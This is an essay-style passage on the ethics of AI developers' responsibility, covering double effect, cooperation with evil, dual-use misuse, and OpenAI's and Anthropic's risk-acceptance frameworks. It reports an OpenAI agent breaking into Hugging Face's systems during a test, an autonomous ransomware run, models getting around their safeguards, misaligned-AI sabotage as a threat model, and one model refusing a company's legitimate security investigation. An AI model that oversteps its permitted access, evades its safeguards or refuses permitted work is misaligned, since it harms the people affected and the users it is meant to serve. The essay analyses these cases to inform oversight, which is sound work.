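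Double effect is more useful when a company profits from the harm itself. In *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business* (2020), Monge and Hsieh argue that it can guide companies where the law has gaps or goes unenforced, and they use it to explain why payday lending is exploitative. A comparison with an ordinary bank suggests how that explanation might go. A bank usually loses money when a customer cannot repay, so the customer's trouble is not part of its plan. If a payday lender makes most of its profit from people who cannot repay and keep renewing their loans, its business depends on their trouble. Cigarette companies similarly depend on addiction to bring customers back, although the cancer is a side effect.

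Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for $20 a month to a million people. The chatbot is designed to remember their lives and greet them with "I missed you". Twenty thousand of them become so attached that they stop seeing their friends. An ordinary subscriber stays for 5 months and pays $100, while an attached subscriber stays for 25 months and pays $500. Total revenue is $108 million, of which $8 million comes from the attached subscribers staying longer than ordinary ones.

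Those figures alone do not show that the company is using the harm as a means, because a business can profit from a harm without intending it, as an undertaker profits from deaths. It depends on whether the company's plan relies on the attachment. Harry Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, quotes the philosopher Alison Hills, who holds that people who intend a result choose their actions according to whether those actions contribute to it, and monitor their success at achieving it. The company would be using attachment as a means if it kept the greeting because tests showed that it made lonely people stay longer. The same would be true if engineers found that suggesting a break after two hours would halve the number of isolated users, and managers rejected the change because subscriptions would fall. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra for emotional reliance, but counted it as a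 fault, which is some evidence that reliance was not part of the plan.

The company might reply that it wanted people to enjoy the product and keep paying, and that nobody had to lose any friends for that. This is an instance of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. If people can describe their means narrowly enough, almost any harm becomes a side effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave an extreme example, a terror bomber who does not strictly need the civilians to be dead. He needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over, and he would not object if they then came back to life.

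One response is that some descriptions are too narrow to be honest. Antony Duff, whom Gould quotes, finds it absurd to say that someone could intend to cut off a living person's head without intending their death. This response works reasonably well for Bennett's bomber but not for the chatbot, because attachment and isolation are less tightly connected than beheading and death. Most people who are fond of a product still see their friends.

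Warren Quinn asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. If that involvement harms them, he called it direct agency, whether or not the harm itself was useful. The terror bomber is a direct agent because he uses the civilians to frighten their government, while the tactical bomber has no use for the people near the factory. The chatbot company makes use of its lonely customers' attachment, and the attachment harms them, so on Quinn's account the company is a direct agent even if their isolation did not help it. Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the same harm would need as a side effect.

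Quinn's version seems to count self-sacrifice and self-defence as direct agency. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends uses his own body, and a person who kills an attacker uses force on the attacker to stop him. Anyone who accepts Quinn's version therefore needs another explanation of why these acts are permissible, even though Aquinas began with the case of self-defence. According to the Stanford entry, no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged. For companies that earn money from a harmful attachment, Quinn's question still seems the best one available, because it can be answered from product plans and test results without deciding exactly how narrowly to describe an aim.

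### Does intention affect what is permissible?

The principle of double effect assumes that the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it matters morally. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, generally think it does not, since the two bombers kill the same number of people. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick proposed that, in moral and legal discussion, "intended" should cover every consequence that a person foresees as certain or probable. He wrote that "we cannot evade responsibility for any foreseen consequences of our acts" by pleading that we did not want them.

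This proposal overlooks that foreseeing a result and intending it are different states of mind that lead to different behaviour. In Michael Bratman's example, a marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his shoes, but he does not plan how to wear them down, and he will not rub them on the kerb afterwards if they survive. Sidgwick could accept this distinction, however, because his concern was responsibility. Defenders of double effect agree with him that people are responsible for the harms they foresee. The remaining dispute is whether an intended harm needs a stronger justification than a foreseen harm of the same size.

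For most releases, accepting or rejecting double effect makes little practical difference. If a harm is a side effect, a defender of double effect asks whether the benefits are large enough and whether the developer has tried to reduce the harm, and a consequentialist asks much the same. They disagree about cases like the chatbot, because a consequentialist would weigh the isolated users' suffering against everyone else's enjoyment in the same way whether or not the company relied on that suffering.

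Some philosophers who are not consequentialists also doubt that intention affects permissibility. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a target. She thought it would be strange to tell him to examine his intentions, because he needs to know how important the target is and how many people will die. Gould's version makes the difficulty especially clear because both of his bombers attack the same factory. If the factory's military value justifies the raid, it is hard to explain why the raid would be wrong for a bomber who wants the civilians nearby dead but permissible for one who is merely willing to kill them.

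T. M. Scanlon agrees with Thomson that a bad intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, and he points out that nobody has satisfactorily explained why it would. He thinks a bad intention shows that something was wrong with how the person decided. On this view, if two companies release identical models with identical safeguards, either both releases are permissible or neither is. If one company's executives never cared who got hurt, we can think less of them without thinking their release any worse.

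The best reply is that intentions affect what people do next. If the terror bomber learns that the civilians have moved to a shelter, he has a reason to bomb it, while the tactical bomber does not. Scanlon accepts that intentions matter indirectly, as evidence of future conduct. Future conduct is a large part of what we judge in a developer, because it will go on adjusting the model, reading abuse reports and choosing what to fix. A company that relies on attachment will tend to look for more of it. Thomson's pilot also seems less puzzling if he is choosing a plan, since he can follow the advice "do not adopt a plan that works by killing civilians" without examining his feelings.

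Thomson and Scanlon are probably right about a single release considered on its own. If so, an outsider can judge the release by its likely effects and safeguards, without knowing what the executives wanted, which outsiders can seldom find out. Gould, by contrast, thinks the distinction between intention and foresight is real and morally significant. He still finds the principle too permissive, because its emphasis on what planners intend lets them do too much harm that they only foresee.

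Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre make a different criticism, that the particular reasons in each case are enough to determine whether a harm is permissible. We let a surgeon operate because the patient is dying and agrees to it, and we could say so without mentioning double effect. This criticism has some force against a developer that invokes the principle. A developer that calls the harm a side effect and the benefits proportionate hasn't given an argument until it says what the benefits are and who receives them.

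### The chairman and the environment

The principle also depends on people being able to tell what someone intended before they decide whether the act was wrong. Joshua Knobe tested this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003) by giving each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits. In one story he adds that it will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help it. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the predicted effect occurs.

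Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally. The chairman had the same attitude and foresaw the effect equally in both stories, so the difference seems to come from whether the effect was bad.

This is a problem for double effect because we may be reasoning backwards. We are supposed to establish that a harm was intended and then conclude that the act needs a stronger justification. If we instead call harms intentional because we already disapprove of them, applying the principle only restates our disapproval. Two people may disagree about what a company intended only because they disagree about whether it should have released a model.

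Richard Holton has offered a less troubling explanation, in which people are responding to a real difference between the stories. In his account, knowingly breaking a norm is enough to violate it, but fully complying with one requires trying to comply. The chairman knowingly violated a norm against harming the environment, but he wasn't trying to comply with any norm when he happened to help it.

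Another reply draws on Bratman's example of a runner who knowingly wears down his shoes while carrying out his plan. Bratman thinks the runner does this intentionally, even though he does not intend to do it. Knobe asked people whether the chairman acted "intentionally", but double effect depends on what a person intends as an end or a means. Someone could answer yes to Knobe's question while agreeing that the environmental damage was neither an end nor a means. This probably weakens the threat without removing it, because few people distinguish "intentionally" from "intend" when they are angry. A company that says "we did not intend this" may be correct in the philosopher's sense and still sound to most of the public as though it is lying.

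### Can a company intend anything?

The chairman in Knobe's story has a mind, but it is less clear whether a company can have intentions. Velasquez, who applied double effect to drug companies, argued elsewhere that only the people inside a company literally have them. On his view, saying that a company intends something is a figure of speech, like saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer.

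Peter French, by contrast, thought that we can say a company acts for reasons of its own. A company has rules about who decides what, and policies that the decisions are meant to serve. When a decision follows those rules and is made for reasons that fit the policies, French thought we can say the company acted for those reasons, even if the people involved had private ones. A manager may vote to release a model because she wants a promotion, but her promotion is not the company's reason for releasing it.

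Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a further argument for treating groups as agents, which begins with a voting puzzle. Suppose a committee of three will release a model only if its safeguards are good enough and its benefits are large enough:

| | Safeguards good enough? | Benefits large enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
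| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the committee votes on each question separately, it finds the safeguards and the benefits sufficient and releases the model, although two of its three members oppose the release. Only Ada then believes the company's official justification, so we could not have discovered it by asking the members what they thought and going with the majority.

Applying the principle only to individuals would exempt too many decisions, because large organisations divide up the work. The product manager who chooses a plan may never read the report of the tester who foresaw its harm, so perhaps nobody both foresaw the harm and decided to accept it. But the company published the forecast in its system card and approved the plan through its own procedure, so it makes sense to attribute both to the company. We may be able to do this without deciding whether a company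 literally has a mind.

Hills's account of intention applies well to companies, because they keep written records of how they choose actions to achieve a result and how they monitor success. If a company pays its product managers a bonus for every extra minute that users spend talking to a chatbot, longer conversations are one of its aims, regardless of how its executives feel about lonely people.

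## Does it matter that a user, not the developer, does the harm?

The tactical bomber kills people with his own bombs, whereas a company that sells a voice-copying model supplies a tool that someone else chooses to misuse. For example, a fraudster might use the model to copy a man's voice, then call the man's grandmother and ask her for money. The fraudster chose her as his victim and could have changed his mind at any point.

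Most people feel that the user's intervening choice makes a difference. In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, Douglas (2013) describes one way it might. If someone turns a scientist's research into a weapon, the scientist is at most an accomplice, so perhaps the harm should weigh less when the scientist decides whether to publish. Douglas does not say whether this discount is justified. If harm done through other people counted for half, the 500 frauds that the invented voice company forecast would weigh as much as 250 that it committed itself, and the company would still have to justify them.

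### Helping without sharing the aim

Catholic theologians have worked for centuries on this problem, which they call cooperation with evil. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant commits no mortal sin if, for fear of losing his job, he knowingly helps his master climb through a window to rape a woman. According to Flannery (2021) in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, theologians had developed a vocabulary for such cases over the previous century, and the influential moralist Alphonsus Liguori later adopted it.

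Cooperation is "formal" if the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, and "material" if he helps without sharing it. Formal cooperation is always wrong. *Christian Moral Principles* (Grisez, 1983) also counts cooperation as formal when the helper's own plan contains the wrongdoer's plan. A programmer who writes ransomware for a gang cooperates formally even if he only wants the fee. A company that sells a general-purpose model does not cooperate formally with the fraudsters among its customers, but a company that designs a model for fraudsters does.

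Material cooperation is sometimes acceptable, though Grisez warns that the helper may still bear "grave responsibility" for what he helps bring about. National Catholic Register's *Formal vs. Material* gives the innocent example of delivering telephone books, which somebody may use to arrange an abortion. *Formal and Material Cooperation in Evil* quotes a far more culpable example, selling biological toxins to terrorists.

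The magazine Commonweal lists the factors that separate such cases: how close the help is to the wrongful act, how grave the wrong is, what good the help does, whether refusing would stop the wrongdoer, and whether the helper is under duress. Duress partly explains why we do not blame taxpayers for everything their government does. It does little to excuse AI developers, because losing customers to a competitor is more like the servant's fear of dismissal, which Innocent did not accept as an excuse.

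NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, from an American Catholic bioethics centre, says that a person cooperates only if he knows his act "will specifically contribute" to someone's wrongdoing. This seems to favour developers, because a developer with ten million customers does not know which of them are criminals, whereas the servant knew whose ladder he was holding. But if the developer forecasts 500 frauds, it is about as sure as the servant was that it will help somebody do wrong. It would be strange to excuse it only because it has too many customers to know.

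### A chatbot, a hacking agent and open weights

How close a developer's help is to a crime depends on how much the wrongdoer still has to do. A chatbot that explains how phishing emails work leaves the user to write one, find victims and send it. If the chatbot writes the email in the style of the victim's bank, its help is closer to the crime. With an agent that can break into computers, the user may only have to give the order. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that JadePuffer, in July 2026, was the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself. When an agent like that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's machines are helping with the break-in as it happens, so the developer's help seems close to the crime.

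A developer should not be able to reduce its responsibility for misuse by giving up its ability to intervene. When a model's weights are open, an attacker can run it on his own hardware, perhaps years later, which makes the developer less directly involved in the crime. But that distance results from the developer's own decision to release the model in a way it could not reverse.

Help also matters more when the wrongdoer could not do the harm without it. A chatbot answer that repeats a chemistry textbook adds almost nothing for a user who owns the textbook. Happe and colleagues reviewed the misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, and concluded that attackers mostly use models to work faster and rarely to attempt anything new. A skilled gang could therefore probably manage without a hacking agent, but someone who cannot program would need one, so the agent's help is most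 necessary to the people who were least dangerous before. Open weights are most necessary to people banned from hosted services who can afford the hardware.

A developer can most easily judge how serious a user's wrongdoing would be with a chatbot, because it can sort requests by topic and refuse to discuss nerve agents while still discussing lock picking. This is harder with a hacking agent, because the same technique might embarrass a shop or shut down a hospital, and an attacker will describe either as an authorised security test. With open weights, the developer cannot judge requests at all, so it has to consider the worst thing anyone could do with the model after removing its safeguards and training it further.

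Most chatbot answers are about as easy to defend as a telephone book. A hacking agent that anyone with a credit card can use is much harder to defend. Releasing the weights of a weak model is easy to defend, but if a model could help a novice make a weapon, the developer has little in its favour except its distance from the harm and whatever good the model does.

### What scientists owe for the misuse of their work

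Biologists faced this problem before AI developers did. To control periodic mouse plagues in Australia, researchers tried to engineer a virus that would make mice infertile. They instead produced a highly virulent strain of mousepox, which raised the possibility that terrorists could modify smallpox in the same way to overcome existing vaccines. Miller (2013), in *Moral Responsibility, Collective-Action Problems and the Dual-Use Dilemma in Science and Technology*, treats this as a model case of dual-use research.

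Forge (2013), in *Responsible Dual Use*, argues that good intentions do little to excuse scientists, because they are responsible for what they foresee and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. His example is a scientist who works on reprocessing nuclear fuel to run power stations and dispose of waste, knowing that the same process yields material for bombs. Forge says the scientist's reply that bombs were never the aim "will not wash". Williams-Jones, in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, adds that focusing on intent distracts from asking who could have noticed the risk and acted on it.

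Forge concedes that supplying the means to harm is not the same as harming, so a rule against harming people does not automatically forbid it. Miller offers a separate rule, the "no means to harm principle", which forbids foreseeably giving people the means to do great harm if they will do it given the chance. The rule has exceptions, such as arming the police. It also does not cover baseball bats, although people hit each other with them, because bats are neither a new way to harm people nor a way to do it on a large scale. This limit sensibly keeps the rule from forbidding everything, but when applied to AI it might miss harms like fraud and harassment, where each case is fairly small and familiar but one product can contribute to thousands of them.

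In *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013), Suzanne Uniacke asks whether the principle of double effect covers harm that someone else does. Her typical double-effect case is a driver whose brakes fail and who swerves away from children on a crossing, knowing that she will hit a pedestrian. The driver is nearly certain of the harm and causes it directly, whereas a researcher often cannot tell how likely misuse is, partly because it depends on what somebody else decides. Uniacke therefore concludes that dual-use research is not a standard case of double effect, though she sees no reason in principle why double effect could not apply to harm done through others.

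She compares two people who foresee somebody else's wrongdoing. A bartender takes a job knowing that, however careful he is, he will almost certainly serve someone eventually who drives drunk and may kill somebody. Another person refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding, even though the Gestapo threaten to torture a hostage. Unlike the bartender, who supplies the drink, the person who refuses gives the torturers nothing they need.

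Uniacke concludes from this that we are responsible for what another person does if we can reasonably foresee it and our own action gives them the means or the opportunity. By "responsible" she means that we must take the harm into account and be able to justify our part in it, not necessarily that we are to blame. We also have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm.

A developer that expects fraudsters to use its model meets both conditions. Uniacke's account seems more useful here than a general rule that harm done by others counts for less, because it sets out what the developer must do. The bartender should stop serving a customer who is obviously drunk and holding car keys. A developer sees less of any one customer than a bartender does, but it can find patterns by comparing thousands of accounts. We probably don't need double effect to reach these conclusions, and Uniacke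 herself wonders whether we do.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Her first condition concerns what someone could reasonably foresee, even if they never thought about it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate its limits with a machine that kills a random person whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. Nobody can blame you for the death if you have never heard of the machine, but you can't escape blame for throwing a rock at someone's head by refusing to think about where it will land.

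Trusilo and Danks argue that the military use of civilian AI is like the case of the rock. The defence contractor Palantir has demonstrated a battlefield assistant built on an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI, and they found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for war. Developers know that their systems can do many things, so they can foresee that armies, militias and terrorists will use them.

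One objection to holding developers responsible is that we do not hold hammer manufacturers responsible for murders. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI differs from earlier tools because it can improve almost every other technology, from missile design to targeting. This explains why the harm could be large, but it does not quite answer the objection, since hammer murders are foreseeable too. A better answer is that a developer can at least make a model that usually refuses to help with an attack, while a manufacturer has no way to stop a hammer from being used as a weapon.

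A developer can also foresee military use without foreseeing a wrong. Ukraine has used commercial facial recognition software to identify dead soldiers, and it is hard to see why the software's maker should regret that. Developers need to ask both whether armies will use the product and which military uses would be wrong.

Trusilo and Danks think developers can reduce, or even discharge, their responsibility by doing three things. Before release, they should have novices and experts use the system to find out how much it helps each group plan an attack. They should put hidden watermarks in the model's weights and outputs so that investigators can trace a misused model to its source. They should also monitor for conflict-related use and report it through a government-led system.

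These measures are not equally useful. Testing prevents nothing unless the developer acts on the results. A watermark in the weights helps only after the harm is done, and only if investigators obtain the model. Monitoring can stop an attack in progress, but a developer cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. A company that releases open weights could therefore test and watermark its model carefully and still never learn that anyone was misusing it.

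### Does responsibility pass to the user?

A developer might accept all this and still say that the user, who made the final choice, bears the whole responsibility. This view has considerable merit. Adults decide what to do with the things they buy, and treating a fraudster as one link in a causal chain does not take his choice seriously enough. We also would not want the makers of word processors to read our letters to check for blackmail.

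Most users of a general-purpose model are also innocent, and restrictions affect them too. Happe and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI agent, during a test of its hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use Anthropic's Opus to investigate, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards made it refuse, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

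Happe and colleagues also compare the user to someone who delegates a task to an agent and remains responsible for what the agent foreseeably does. They assume that the model contains no backdoor and that nobody built it for malicious purposes. The comparison shows that a user cannot hand all of the responsibility to the developer, but the developer may still be responsible too. One person's responsibility does not necessarily reduce another's, just as two people who rob a bank together are each fully responsible for the robbery.

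In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave 81 people a story in which a user orders an AI to hack bank accounts. The developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks, and had released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants blamed the user more than the developer, but their ratings of how much each had caused the losses did not differ significantly. They thought the developer was best placed to foresee the losses.

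In a second version, read by 78 people, the developer had skipped the tests and the user had only asked the AI to make money. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, which suggests that people do not judge a developer much more leniently for having skipped tests. These results come from one fictional crime, and they measure public opinion rather than actual responsibility. Still, they suggest that the public will not readily accept "the user did it" as a complete defence.

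The main reason not to let the user's guilt excuse the developer is that the developer can stop many harmful users at once. Suppose a model has ten million users and one in 100,000 is a fraudster. Each of those 100 fraudsters controls only his own crimes, and the police have to find them one at a time, usually after the money has gone. The developer could stop 60 of them with a single filter. If the filter also blocks one honest user in 1,000, it will affect about 10,000 people, which may be a good reason to design a better filter or even to do without one. But the developer has to make and defend that decision, and blaming the fraudsters does not explain why it chose not to have a filter.

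The developer cannot rely on the user to prevent harm, either. Some agents ask a person to approve each important step. This helps an honest user avoid accidents, but Happe and colleagues point out that an attacker will click "approve".

Foresight and the power to prevent harm are better guides to responsibility than causal relevance alone. The law uses a similar idea. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a later person's act does not necessarily end the first person's liability if that act falls within the risk the first person created. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed instead that, by default, everyone who is causally relevant to a harm bears full responsibility for it, whatever they intended. He allows exceptions, but his proposal would need many, since the company that supplied the electricity is causally relevant too.

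Happe and colleagues test these limits with the case of a toolmaker who builds a hacking agent for security professionals and gives it the best safeguards available. Somebody later replaces the language model inside it with a stronger one, which gets around the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. They rightly think it would be unfair to blame the toolmaker. But this excuse doesn't last indefinitely, because once a few generations of models have got around their safeguards, a toolmaker can foresee that the next one might too, even without knowing how.

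A developer's responsibility also continues after release. The theologian Charles Camosy, in Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, says that producers have an "ongoing moral relationship" to how people use what they make. Catholic Exchange describes "passive cooperation", which means failing to prevent a wrong that one had a duty to prevent. If a developer learns in March that a gang is using its model to rob pensioners, but does not close the gang's account until June, it shares responsibility for the frauds in April and May.

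## How do AI developers record that they accept a risk?

In July 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models after rating them High for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that it had added safeguards to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and release of AI models pass "a societal cost-benefit test". Both statements are risk acceptances, which are written decisions to go ahead despite the remaining risk. The value of such a statement depends on the rule it had to satisfy, who was allowed to make it, and the argument behind it.

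### What the frameworks require

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated High until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could create unprecedented ones. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and can recommend approving the release, testing further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decides. OpenAI (2026) has since published a second framework on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but it kept the older one as the foundation.

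Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four threats that the company considers catastrophic, a word it uses for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence:

- People with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- Well-resourced teams develop new kinds, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- Misaligned AI systems commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, such as inside an AI company.
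- AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the global balance of power.

For each threat, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For known weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet some of these standards itself but does not commit to following all of them while its competitors do not. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest in early December.

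| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms covered** | Known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| **Acceptable risk** | A "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely | Risks "sufficiently minimized" |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
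| **Are benefits part of the test?** | Yes, in each Risk Report | The release rule does not mention them |

OpenAI's rule resembles Walzer's demand that soldiers reduce the harm they foresee. Anthropic's policy also includes something like the principle of double effect's requirement of a proportionate reason.

Whether a risk is small enough depends on the benefit of taking it. People accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying in heart surgery, but nobody would accept it for a haircut. When OpenAI judges that it has minimised a risk "sufficiently", it presumably has some benefit in mind, but its rule does not require it to name the benefit. There is a case for not requiring this, because a company that has to list the benefits of its own product will always find some, and may use them to justify not improving a safeguard.

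At both companies, the people who accept the risk also run the business, or work for those who do. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision together. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. As internal checks, Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't give anyone outside the company a vote on whether to accept a risk.

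Anthropic revised its policy four times between late February and July. Some revision is sensible, because nobody can write good thresholds for abilities that do not exist yet. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that Anthropic or a competitor would change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. He also expects them to act if a model were obviously dangerous but had not technically crossed a threshold. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when this seems pointless, because a commitment is meant to hold when the company would rather not keep it.

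### How Anthropic's ratings changed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering its models up to July 15. Three of its four ratings were higher than in February:

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
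| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic raised its risk rating for automated research from "very low" in its February report to "low" in its August report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August report, misses this change, counting only two increases and describing the rating as staying at "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model gets nearly everything right on a test, developers cannot tell from its score whether it is slightly better than the last model or far better.

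The two misalignment ratings may also cover different harms. In February, Anthropic included disasters a model might cause through "more innocent mistakes" in an important setting. Mowshowitz reports that the August version explicitly excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. If so, the rating rose even though Anthropic was counting fewer causes of harm.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a strict definition separating "low" from "very low" or "medium". But he describes one case where Anthropic gave numbers, for new biological weapons. For each group that might want such a weapon, it estimated a 1% to 10% chance of a serious attempt and a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt would succeed. It put the chance that a finished weapon would be used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

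Multiplying the three lowest figures gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000. Multiplying the three highest gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Anthropic's range for the overall risk per decade was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50. Each end of that range is ten times the corresponding product, as we would expect with about ten such groups.

One in 50 per decade is a frightening chance of a catastrophe that Anthropic thinks could be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. The figure seems to describe the catastrophe rather than Claude's contribution to it, so it does not show that "low" means 2%. Mowshowitz objects that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. He also thinks 1% to 10% is too low a chance of an attempt if the groups include large states, given how states have behaved. Still, the estimate is more useful than the word "low" because readers can dispute particular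 numbers in it.

### The model is not capable enough

In February, Anthropic accepted two of its four risks mainly because Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, could not do what each threat required. It judged that the model was far from able to automate research fully, and that it could not yet give well-resourced teams meaningful help with new weapons or give novices enough help to develop them. For new weapons, the only protection listed in the report's summary was continued monitoring of what models could do. OpenAI likewise explained that GPT-5.6 was not Critical for cybersecurity because, in tests, the models could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

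This is the most reassuring reason a developer can give, if it is true, because nobody has to trust a filter to stop a model from doing something it cannot do. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Four weeks after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its next model, Astra.

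Automated research shows how difficult it can be to tell when the argument no longer holds. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year's gains in hardware and efficiency are together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year's gains would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because other things also limit it.

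According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tested the first condition by asking models to find the causes of problems that its staff had already solved. Its unreleased Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Model 2 scored below that, but the gap is not large for a field in which scores can rise by eight points between models.

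METR has reviewed this argument twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", because the overall argument was weak in places and so was Anthropic's interpretation of some of its evidence. METR was criticising the reasoning, so the rating could still be correct. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic treats crossing the threshold as an early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived.

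The disagreement matters because Anthropic's policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. If the company's estimate is too low, it underestimates the danger and is also not required to get the outside review that could correct the mistake. METR was reviewing the August report anyway, so no harm came of it this time.

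### The safeguards are good enough

When a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will stop the harm. OpenAI relies on this argument to accept the risk of releasing GPT-5.6. The company reasons that an attacker has to complete several steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards put barriers in the way of each one. Besides refusal training and monitoring for suspicious patterns, OpenAI uses programs that check the two larger models' answers as they are generated and can interrupt unsafe ones. It also reserves the most sensitive abilities for users it trusts.

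To support this, OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It also says it spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on powerful chips searching automatically for ways around its protections. These figures show a serious effort, but they do not show how much risk remains. Blocking ten times as much could mean that the old safeguards missed a great deal, that the new ones also stop many harmless requests, or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards hinder some legitimate users, who can retry their request on a less capable model.

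Anthropic relied on its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons because its tests showed that Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge in both fields. These safeguards included filters that check conversations in real time, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and manual vetting of users who need an exemption. In February, the company rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

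At that time, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not running on a large stream of conversations with contractors who gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026. Mowshowitz puts the number of contractors at roughly 50,000, so the 133 million chats average about 2,700 per contractor. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August and retroactively changed its February rating to "low".

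The gap probably did little direct damage, because the contractors were doing paid work and very few people want to build a biological weapon. Anthropic was mainly worried that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere, and Mowshowitz thinks this is the right concern. When Anthropic accepted the risk in February, it could test how well its filters recognised dangerous requests, but that test did not cover conversations that never passed through the filters. The Next Web considers the gap more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. That seems fair, because the gap was an actual flaw in safeguards that Anthropic had relied on, whereas the change in rating mostly reflected greater uncertainty.

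In de Zwart and Pomorska's terms, the gap was an accident rather than a trade-off, since nobody at Anthropic had considered and permitted it. But a company can foresee that some of its safeguards will fail without its noticing, even if it cannot predict which. A sensible acceptance of risk would therefore allow for such failures and include how the company checks that each safeguard is switched on, which is simpler than checking whether the safeguard can resist a clever attacker.

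### Adding up the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's most elaborate acceptance concerns misaligned models. The August report divides dangerous flaws into three kinds. Some are known. Others are unknown and "pervasive", which means that they affect the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations. The rest are unknown and "context-dependent", so they appear only in particular situations that the tests may not have included. For each kind *i*, Anthropic breaks the risk into three parts:

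risk = Σ *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × *u*ᵢ

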